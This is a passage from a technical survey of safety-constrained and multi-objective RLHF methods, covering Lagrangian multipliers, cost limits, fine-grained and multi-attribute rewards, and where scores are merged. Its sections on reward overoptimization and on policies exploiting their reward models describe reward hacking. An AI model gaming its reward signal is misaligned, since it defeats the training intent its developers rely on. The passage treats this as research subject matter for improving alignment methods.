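| Model and training | Average cost | Cost at or below zero | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
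| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF is a clear case of compensation. Its average cost is almost 7 below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses have a cost above zero. RePO also raised the average helpfulness score of both models slightly, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the per-response penalty. But RePO also never lowers λ, and it reached a lower average cost on both models. A fairer comparison would set Safe RLHF's limit strict enough to reach the same average cost, then count the remaining harmful responses.

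### A margin for error and a final test

A sample can also meet an average limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for this during training and a test afterwards. Their method, HC-RLHF, requires

$$\bar{C} + K S \le \tau$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the sample, $S$ is the standard deviation and τ is the limit. $K$ is larger when the developer wants more confidence or has fewer samples. After training, the model answers held-out prompts, and Student's t-test gives an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. Under the test's assumptions, the chance of returning a model that violates the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

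With δ = 10% and a limit of zero, the ten responses from before would fail because the upper bound on their average is 0.38, even though the average itself is −1. A hundred responses in the same proportions would pass with a bound of −0.61, even though ten of them are harmful. The test accounts for uncertainty in the average, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones.

The margin does discourage compensation during training, because extreme costs increase the standard deviation. In Chittepu and colleagues' gradient, each cost $C$ effectively becomes

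$$C + K\,\frac{C^2 - 2\bar{C}\,C}{2S}$$

The formula for $K$ gives about 0.56 for a batch of 100 and 4,000 test prompts. With this $K$ and the average and spread of the ten responses, a cost of +8 counts as about 15.4, a cost of −2 still counts as −2, and a cost of −10 counts as only about −2.6. An extremely harmless response therefore offsets much less harm than it would in a plain average.

HC-RLHF merges reward and cost into one score before calculating an advantage. It has no critics and instead uses each of two responses to a prompt as the baseline for the other.

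In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B at δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no violations in 30 trials would be about 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 to −12 on Llama3.2-3B, with one trial each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

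These results depend on a cost scale with no fixed zero, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the loss terms that tie the sign of the cost to the safety labels. An arbitrary shift in the scale could therefore turn a pass into a failure. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the training prompts.

None of this is an argument against the Lagrangian method itself. HC-RLHF also trains with a multiplier, and a developer could run its final test on a Safe RLHF model.

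RAD, a newer method from Chittepu and colleagues, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method keeps the model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so the trade-off never enters the weights.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

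In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues object to the moving multiplier because it needs tuning and can make training unstable. Their method, CS-RLHF, fixes λ at 20 and applies it only when the batch's average cost exceeds the limit. Otherwise the policy trains on helpfulness alone.

CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, which outputs a probability of harm. Suppose it gives the refusal 0.05 and the complete answer 0.95. The advantage of the refusal's first token is then −2 when the penalty is off and +7 when it's on. Because λ is 20 from start to finish, an observer can't learn anything about a particular run from its value. A record of which batches went over the limit would be useful.

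This still limits only the average, so with a limit of 0.5 nearly half the responses could be harmful. Pandit and colleagues argue that limiting every response instead would make training brittle, because the worst violations would dominate it.

They also prove that the excess over the limit is at most ε if λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible magnitude of the reward. However, the proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a nonnegative average reward, and Bradley-Terry rewards can be negative. Doubling the required λ removes the need for this assumption. If rewards range from −10 to 10, λ = 20 then guarantees only that the excess is at most 1, which is uninformative if the cost can't exceed 1.

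The experiments vary the cost model and the training rule separately. The table shows human judgements of responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get around safety training.

| Cost model | Training rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
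| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty improved safety by 10.5 points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order.

Part of this gap may come from the settings. A cost between 0 and 1 can exceed a limit of 0.5 by at most 0.5, so a multiplier tuned for Safe RLHF's wider cost scale would rise slowly. A weight of 20 is also four times the cap in PKU-Alignment's launch script. The penalty may never have switched off, either. Pandit and colleagues list limits of −0.4 and −0.5, and if those are literal, every batch exceeded them, though the minus sign may just reflect a different convention.

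A fixed weight also needs tuning. At λ = 30, every response in Pandit and colleagues' test was within the limit, but helpfulness dropped sharply.

They also argue that in Safe RLHF's cost model, comparisons between harmless responses can push the cost of the less harmless one above zero, because $k$ responses produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. In their example with five responses, a response labeled harmless gets a cost of about 0.1. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' safety labels in every comparison, so each label is counted more times as comparisons are added. With that weighting, the response's cost is −0.45, which is on the harmless side of zero.

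Pandit and colleagues also report that the Safe RLHF cost model marked 422 of 466 safe test responses as unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured. A mismatch in scale or threshold could explain the difference.

### Oscillation and the last policy

The policy and the multiplier react to each other with a delay. By the time a rising λ has made the policy harmless enough, λ may be too high, so the policy becomes overcautious and λ then falls too far. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than standard RLHF because it optimizes the policy and the multiplier at once.

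Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game in which one player picks $x$ to maximize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ per step, or about 17% at α = 0.6. The average of their positions can still approach the solution, but developers release a single policy, usually from the end of training.

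Optimistic primal-dual methods counter this by using a prediction of the next gradient. In Li and colleagues' implementation, the multiplier update uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of the current gradient $g_t$. If the gradient falls from 2 to 1, the update uses 0, and λ stops rising before cost has fallen to the limit. If the gradient rises from 1 to 2, the update uses 3, and λ rises faster.

The last policy and the last multiplier λ provably converge to the solution if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, the policy provably ends up only near the solution, at a distance that depends on approximation errors. The proof uses a prediction step for the policy, but the language-model experiment updates the policy with ordinary PPO and predicts only the multiplier's gradient.

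In that experiment, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the Beaver score models. The optimistic version met the limit, and the standard version ended up less safe. But they deliberately chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. Their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, so the result doesn't show that Safe RLHF is unstable at its usual settings. Choosing among checkpoints, as Dai and colleagues did, also gives some protection against a bad final step.

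The final λ would be more informative if λ converged, because the last value of an oscillating λ depends on when training stopped. A converged λ approximates the rate at which expected reward would rise if the harm limit were loosened, though still pooled over all prompts.

### Limits on the rewards themselves

Limits can also apply to qualities that the developer wants. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which appeared in the same month as Safe RLHF. They studied rewards that combine several reward models, each scoring a different aspect of a text. Raising one of these scores improves the text up to a point, after which quality declines. Moskovitz and colleagues found that this point depends on how the component models correlate, so testing each one alone can give the wrong limit.

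The method uses constraints to keep each component within its useful range. Each component has its own Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a weight that changes during training. Another version of the method searches for the limits within a single training run.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reran the method with a single reward model. To find the limit, the team first trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted their reward against the score from a more trusted "gold" model. According to the paper, the original method used a tanh function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1, which made them slow to fall after the policy met a constraint. The team clipped them to the same range instead.

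A component's weight can change sign if its range includes negative numbers. Training could then reward a quality early on and penalize it later, once its score has passed the limit. The final multipliers would show only the later stage.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists limits on components as one of several remedies, along with tighter regularization towards the original policy, bounded or reshaped rewards, and stopping training early when warning signs appear.

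## Fine-grained rewards and multi-attribute reward models: where the scores are merged

The merging point is the stage at which a method combines several scores into one number. Safe RLHF does this at the advantage, but most methods do it earlier.

### Possible merging points

Scores can merge as early as the label, as they do when an annotator gives two responses a single overall ranking.

If annotators judge each quality separately, a reward model can predict the separate scores and output one total. Several reward models can also stay separate until the critic, which then learns to predict their weighted sum. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) writes the loss for training on such a sum as

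$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)\Big]$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on score $i$. GRPO instead compares the weighted sum with the group average. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes adding up the rewards first as a standard approach. The review *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose developers added automatic checks, learned reward models and a weighted reward for length. It warns that one component can dominate the gradient.

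GDPO, a variant of GRPO, merges the scores at the advantage, as Safe RLHF does, but without critics. It normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of merging with Lagrange multipliers.

Merging can happen even later. A developer can compute a separate gradient for each score and combine the gradients, or train a separate set of weights for each score and average the weights. A developer can also combine the objectives during text generation, without changing the weights. *ORBIT* (2026), for example, steers a model towards helpful, coherent and concise text this way.

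### Fine-Grained RLHF: which error, and where

An overall ranking of two long answers doesn't show what kind of error the worse one contains or where it is. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected both. Annotators read answers to factual questions alongside source passages and marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted whether the answer as a whole left out important information.

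Annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, and on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance for each sub-sentence, factuality for each sentence and completeness for the whole answer, using a separate reward model for each category. Annotators took about six minutes per question to label errors, the same as to rank answers.

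The relevance and factuality models give +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. The completeness model gives one score on a continuous scale. Each score goes to the last token of its segment, and the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k R_k(t) - \beta\,\ell_t$$

Here $R_k(t)$ is the score for category $k$ if one of its segments ends at token $t$ and zero otherwise, and $\ell_t$ is the token's log-ratio. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

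Suppose a sentence in the middle of an answer is true, but its second half is irrelevant. The sentence's last token gets −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, a total of 0.2 before the KL penalty. Someone who knew the weights could recover both scores from this total, because the four possible combinations give different totals (0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8).

The next step merges the scores. Wu and colleagues' algorithm takes several reward models but trains only one critic, which predicts the sum of all the rewards still to come. Each advantage therefore combines rewards from different categories over the rest of the answer. An irrelevant sub-sentence lowers the total by 0.6 compared with a relevant one, and a false sentence lowers it by 1.0 compared with a true one. Five irrelevant sub-sentences therefore lower the total by 3.0, the same as three false sentences.

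The advantage carried some information about where an error was, but didn't show what kind of error it was. The decay parameter κ was 0.95, so a reward 20 tokens away had about 36% of the weight of an immediate one, and tokens close to an error were penalized more.

### What each kind of detail contributed

One of Wu and colleagues' experiments scored only toxicity, so it tests the effect of where in the text the reward is given on its own. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored text from GPT-2 either once at the end or after every sentence. With scoring after every sentence, the reward for each sentence was the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score. These rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the two methods differed mainly in when the reward arrived.

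The highest toxicity among four samples per prompt averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward at the end, and 0.081 after training with a reward per sentence. The text was also more fluent with sentence rewards. But the team tuned the two setups separately, and used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the single reward. They found that a higher coefficient leads to higher toxicity, so the weaker penalty may explain part of the gap.

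They removed one reward model at a time from the question-answering task to see whether the categories mattered. The table shows the share of segments that the reward models judged free of errors, the average completeness score and the average answer length.

| Reward models used | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
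| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the source passages when it was trained without the relevance model, and it answered directly and often made things up when it was trained without the factuality model. Each score clearly affected what the policy learned, even though all three shared a critic.

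Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer length from 110 to 75. You can't tell from a short answer which weight produced it, because removing the factuality model also made answers short.

Fine-Grained RLHF also did better than training on overall preferences. Annotators preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The two methods differ in both kinds of detail, however, and the preference reward model was weak, ranking only 57.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether separate critics would have helped further.

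### HelpSteer: five ratings and three ways to use them

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets rate each response by category but don't mark locations within it. In *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated about 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected a smaller set of 21,362 responses for *HelpSteer2*, with at least three annotators rating each one instead of a single annotator. They then trained a reward model to predict all five ratings.

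The five scores can overlap in what they measure. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so a critic for each would mostly learn the same thing. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness.

Wang, Dong and colleagues used the ratings to train policies in three ways. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model or critic. For this, they marked the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the better one and dropped ties, so the other four ratings had no direct effect. (A second round of DPO used the total described next.)

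For PPO, they combined three of the reward model's five outputs into a "goodness score":

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

They chose these weights because the total best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The total excludes complexity and verbosity, although the reward model predicts both.

The remaining method, SteerLM, never combines the ratings into a single score. The reward model rates example responses on each attribute, and the policy learns to write a response given the prompt and the desired ratings. A user can then ask for high correctness and low verbosity. Because the ratings are part of the policy's input, the trained model can respond to each one separately.

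No method was best on every test. An improved version of SteerLM scored highest on MT-Bench, which tests multi-part instructions, while DPO scored highest on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.603 to 0.563, and Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect this was because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. The methods also differ in their algorithms and prompts, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of where the scores are merged.

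Later in the series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preferences to the ratings, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covered preferences across more tasks and languages. When annotators give an overall preference, they merge the separate qualities into a single label.

### Two profiles with the same total

Suppose the HelpSteer2 reward model scores two responses to the same prompt. Response A is useful and well written but mostly wrong. Response B is accurate but doesn't do what the user wanted.

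| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Response B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5.2 |

The reward model's output shows what is wrong with each response, but PPO receives the same score, 5.2, for both. Helpfulness and correctness are highly correlated, so such profiles were rare in the data, but a policy under training may produce responses unlike those in the data.

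Separate critics wouldn't remove the tie. Suppose each critic predicts the average rating for its attribute in HelpSteer2: 2.87 for helpfulness, 2.96 for correctness and 3.64 for coherence. With κ = 1, the weighted advantages of the first token are

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | +0.74 | −1.57 | +0.16 | −0.67 |
| Response B | −1.21 | +0.83 | −0.29 | −0.67 |

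A log of these advantages would show a negative correctness advantage for A and a negative helpfulness advantage for B. But the update lowers the probability of both opening tokens with the same strength. A single critic that predicted the average total of 5.87 would give the same combined advantage. Later tokens can get different advantages, because the critics' predictions depend on the text so far.

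Where the scores are merged still matters. DPO on the helpfulness ratings would train the model to prefer A, while PPO on the total would reward both responses equally.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

HelpSteer2's formula uses the same weights for every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too rigid, because safety should count for more when a prompt is dangerous than when it asks for help with mathematics. They designed their reward model, ArmoRM, to predict 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, so that people could check, for example, whether a response scored well mainly because it was long.

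The attribute scores were trained on ratings rather than preference pairs, because a pair records which response was better but not by how much. Two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3.

A small neural network, the gating network, turns the prompt into 19 weights that add up to one. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - c_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

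where $r_i$ is the score for attribute $i$ and $g_i$ its weight. The constants $c_i$ remove the correlation between each attribute and verbosity, measured on a reference dataset. Without this correction, most attributes would favor longer responses. The gating network learns its weights from preference pairs while the rest of the model stays frozen.

Suppose a response scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness after the correction, and no other attribute has any weight. If the prompt is dangerous and the weights are 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, the total is 0.76. If the prompt is a mathematics question and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the total is 0.27. All responses to the same prompt get the same weights.

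The 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model that its main network came from scored 83.6, and a 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 reward model scored 89.3. Using readable attributes evidently didn't make the reward model less accurate, though the extra training data may explain some of its gain over the Bradley-Terry model.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models, can analyse each of ArmoRM's 19 scores separately. It doesn't summarize the final score as a single direction inside the network, because the weights change with the prompt. Someone with ArmoRM and a policy's saved training responses could recompute every attribute score and weight, but a policy trained on ArmoRM's standard output gets only $R$.

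### Choosing a score instead of adding

A developer can also use only one of the scores for each response. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The policy got the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the response's safety score was below a threshold. Otherwise it got the helpfulness score.

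Under this rule, a refusal of the serial-killer question would not be penalized for being unhelpful, because only its safety score would count. Anyone with the prompt tags and both scores could work out which reward model had supplied the training signal, but the policy receives only a single number that isn't labeled with its source.

*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a method for training text-to-speech models, randomly assigns each prompt to one reward and sets the others to zero, so it never adds together rewards on different scales. A record of the assignments would show which reward each prompt's update was based on.

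### Rubric rewards

Rubric-based rewards replace general attributes with a checklist, often written for a particular prompt. A judge, usually another language model, checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is commonly the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name the likely cause, give the right dose, list side effects and explain when to see a doctor. With equal weights, an answer that gives the wrong dose and one that omits side effects both score 0.75 if they meet the other three criteria.

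The checklist is easier to read than an attribute score because each item has a plain meaning. But the two answers still get the same reward, even though the wrong dose is the more dangerous mistake. A larger weight on the dose would give these answers different rewards, though other combinations of errors could still tie.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent rubrics as one of the settings where GRPO's single advantage per response is often a poor fit.

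### Separate advantages for separate blocks

Pavlenko and colleagues propose a way to avoid merging when each score applies to a different part of the text. In their main experiment, a model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence $q$ that the solution is right. An existing method trains on the single reward

$$c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A correct solution with zero confidence scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong solution with zero confidence also scores 0. GRPO therefore gives every token of both responses the same advantage, although one solved the problem and misjudged its answer while the other failed and judged its answer correctly.

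Blockwise Advantage Estimation computes the advantage for the solution's tokens only from correctness, and the advantage for the confidence statement's tokens only from how accurate that confidence was. It compares each confidence statement only with others in the group that followed a solution with the same correctness. During training, a token's position therefore shows which score drove its update.

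The method performed about as well as the single reward in both accuracy and calibration, so its main benefit is that developers don't have to design a combined formula. It requires text whose parts can each be assigned to one objective, but a phrase like "I cannot help" affects both helpfulness and harm.

### Merging the gradients

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores separate for one step longer than Safe RLHF. It computes a policy gradient for each score and checks whether the gradients conflict, meaning that a small step along one would worsen the other score.

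Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. Adding them gives (0, 1), which doesn't improve helpfulness. ORPG removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, leaving (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both. If the gradients don't conflict, ORPG reduces the influence of the larger one on the direction of the update.

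On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ORPG scored about 0.4 points higher than the best competing method on both helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged over three datasets. The same reward and cost models appear to have provided both the training signal and the evaluation scores, so the policy may partly have learned to exploit them.

The update in the example equals 2 times the helpfulness gradient plus 1.5 times the harmlessness gradient. A policy gradient is proportional to the advantages, so merging the advantages with weights of 2 and 1.5 would produce the same update if clipping has no effect. Separate gradients help to choose the weights, which ORPG recalculates for every batch.

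The table shows where each of the main methods merges its scores. The last column covers only what remains separate at the policy update, not what a developer could reconstruct from saved scores.

| Method | Merging point | Still separate when the policy is updated |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on a single overall ranking | Label | Nothing |
| DPO on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings | Label | Nothing |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | Nothing |
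| PPO on HelpSteer2's goodness score | Reward, before the critic | Nothing |
| Llama 2 | Reward, by choosing one score | Nothing |
| Rubric rewards, when added up | Reward | Nothing |
| HC-RLHF | Reward, before the advantage | Nothing |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Reward at each token, before the critic | Location of errors, in part |
| Safe RLHF and RePO | Advantage | Two critics, outside the policy |
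| GDPO and Constrained GRPO | Advantage, without critics | An advantage per score, until they are added |
| Blockwise Advantage Estimation | Gradient, when the blocks' updates are added | The score that applies to each block |
| ORPG | Gradient | A gradient per score, until they are added |
| Averaging separately trained models | Model parameters | A set of weights per score |
| ORBIT | Text generation | No policy update takes place |
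| SteerLM | No total | The requested attributes, in the policy's input |

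## When keeping advantages separate changes the update

Under ideal conditions, a single critic can produce the same advantages as separate reward and cost critics because advantage estimation is linear, so the policy learns the same thing either way. The updates differ when the multiplier λ changes faster than the single critic can adapt, when the critics make errors, or when a nonlinear step, such as dividing by a standard deviation, comes between the scores and the update.

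### Advantage estimation is linear

Suppose one critic predicts the reward, $V_R$, and another predicts the cost, $V_C$. A developer who wants a single critic would train it on the combined signal $r_t - \lambda c_t$. If its prediction equals $V_R - \lambda V_C$ at every point in the text, its surprise at each step is

$$\delta_t = (r_t - \lambda c_t) + \gamma\big(V_R(s_{t+1}) - \lambda V_C(s_{t+1})\big) - \big(V_R(s_t) - \lambda V_C(s_t)\big) = \delta^R_t - \lambda\,\delta^C_t$$

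Generalized advantage estimation adds up these surprises with the same fading weights for both scores, so

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\kappa)^l\big(\delta^R_{t+l} - \lambda\,\delta^C_{t+l}\big) = \hat A^R_t - \lambda\,\hat A^C_t$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives the combined advantage of Safe RLHF. For the refusal "I cannot help" at λ = 0.5, a single critic would predict 1.0, 0.9 and 0.55 before the three tokens. The finished refusal has a combined score of 0.5. With κ = 1, the first token's advantage is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, or −0.33 after dividing by 1.5, which is the same result as with two critics.

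This holds even if the critics are inaccurate, but both scores have to use the same γ and κ, and λ has to stay fixed for the whole response. A developer who wanted a lower κ for cost than for reward would generally need two critics.

The same argument applies to methods without critics if they only subtract the group average, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

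### When the multiplier moves

The single critic above has to predict $V_R - \lambda V_C$ for the current λ. Suppose $V_R = 2$ and $V_C = 1$ at some point in a response, so the right combined value is 1 when λ = 1 and 0 when λ = 2. If λ jumps from 1 to 2, a single critic still predicts 1 until it has trained on new data, while two critics give the right value immediately.

In general the outdated critic is wrong by the change in λ times $V_C$. Call this error $e(s_t)$. With γ = 1, it changes the advantage at step $t$ by

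$$-e(s_t) + (1-\kappa)\sum_{l\ge1}\kappa^{\,l-1}\,e(s_{t+l})$$

where the error is zero once the response is finished. The first term depends only on the text before the token, so it cancels out of the average update and only adds noise. The sum depends on the token itself and on what follows it, so it can bias the update. At κ = 1 the sum vanishes, and an outdated critic costs nothing but noise.

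The refusal shows how large the bias can be. Suppose λ has just risen from 0.5 to 1, and the single critic still predicts the old values. The table leaves out the division by $1+\lambda$.

| | "I" | "cannot" | "help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right value before the token | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Outdated value | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Right advantage at κ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Outdated advantage at κ = 0 | −0.1 | −0.35 | 1.45 |
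| Right advantage at κ = 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Outdated advantage at κ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.45 |

At κ = 0, the outdated critic makes the first two tokens of the refusal less likely when they should become more likely. At κ = 1, some advantages are still wrong, but the error is the same for every possible token at a given position, so it doesn't favor any of them on average.

A jump from 0.5 to 1 is much larger than a typical step. In the earlier example of Safe RLHF's update rule, λ went from 0.5 to 0.520, which would put a single critic off by only about 0.05 before the word "help". The critic also keeps training, so it may never fall far behind. Two critics should matter more when λ has a large learning rate or oscillates, and when the developer uses a low κ. (They still go out of date when the policy changes, as any critic does.)

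### Errors in the critics

In practice, the reward and cost critics are fitted to limited data, so each makes its own errors. If the reward critic is off by $e_R$ and the cost critic by $e_C$, the combined value is off by $e_R - \lambda e_C$. These errors can cancel or add up, and a large λ magnifies the cost critic's share.

Either design could fit better. At λ = 2/3, the complete answer and the refusal both have a combined score of 1, so a single critic only has to learn a constant. Two critics would each have to learn how the chance of a refusal changes from token to token, even though these changes cancel when the scores are combined. In other cases, the separate scores may be simpler to predict than the combined score.

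Whether separate critics change the update also depends on what they share. If each critic is a linear layer on the same frozen network, fitted to the same data by exact least squares, its predictions are linear in the scores it is fitted to. A layer fitted to $R - \lambda C$ then equals the reward layer minus λ times the cost layer, including their errors. Separate layers can therefore improve the fit only if training also changes the network below them or stops before reaching the least-squares solution.

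There are few direct tests, and the most relevant one comes from image generation, not language. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained an image generator with PPO on several rewards, including how well the image matches the prompt and how much people would like it. Their critic takes the half-finished, noisy image as input and has one small value head per reward on a shared network. They report that progress was consistently slow when all the rewards shared a single head, because the rewards have different scales and respond to different visual features.

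Liang and colleagues describe this result in their account of the method but give no figures. Each of their separate heads also learns its own scale and offset, so rescaling the rewards might have helped the shared head too. Their main results compare the whole method with training without such a critic, so they don't show what the separate heads contributed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method scored 0.924 on a test of whether the right objects appear in the image, compared with 0.771 for GRPO, but it scored lower on human preference (0.313 compared with 0.339).

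### Dividing by the spread

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which isn't a linear step, so adding the reward and cost scores before dividing can give a different update from adding them afterward.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two responses to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the better response earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 in both groups, because doubling the gap between the totals also doubles the standard deviation it divides by. It therefore reinforces a response that meets both goals no more strongly than one that meets a single goal.

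GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$\hat A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

The better response now gets an advantage of 0.71 if it wins on one reward and 1.41 if it wins on both. Normalizing again over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. This step divides every advantage by the same number, so it doesn't change their signs.

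Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to call the right functions in the right format. The table shows averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

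Leaving out the division restores linearity, but here it ruined the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without a common scale, correctness probably outweighed format. A larger weight on format might have fixed this.

In mathematics, the models received rewards for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 29.4% on AIME, a competition test, and GRPO reached 23.1%. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mainly preserved accuracy while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO did better than GRPO on AIME but slightly worse on two of the other four tests. On code with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about as many tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses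 were too long.

Even with separate normalization, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because length was so much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With that rule, GDPO raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but more answers exceeded the limit.

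### What division does to the multiplier

When λ changes during training, adding the scores first creates a further problem. Girgis and colleagues studied it for Constrained GRPO, which adds Lagrange multipliers to GRPO. Let $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$ be the combined score, with weights that add up to one, and let $\sigma_S$ be its standard deviation in the group. GRPO's advantage can then be written in terms of the separately normalized scores $Z$:

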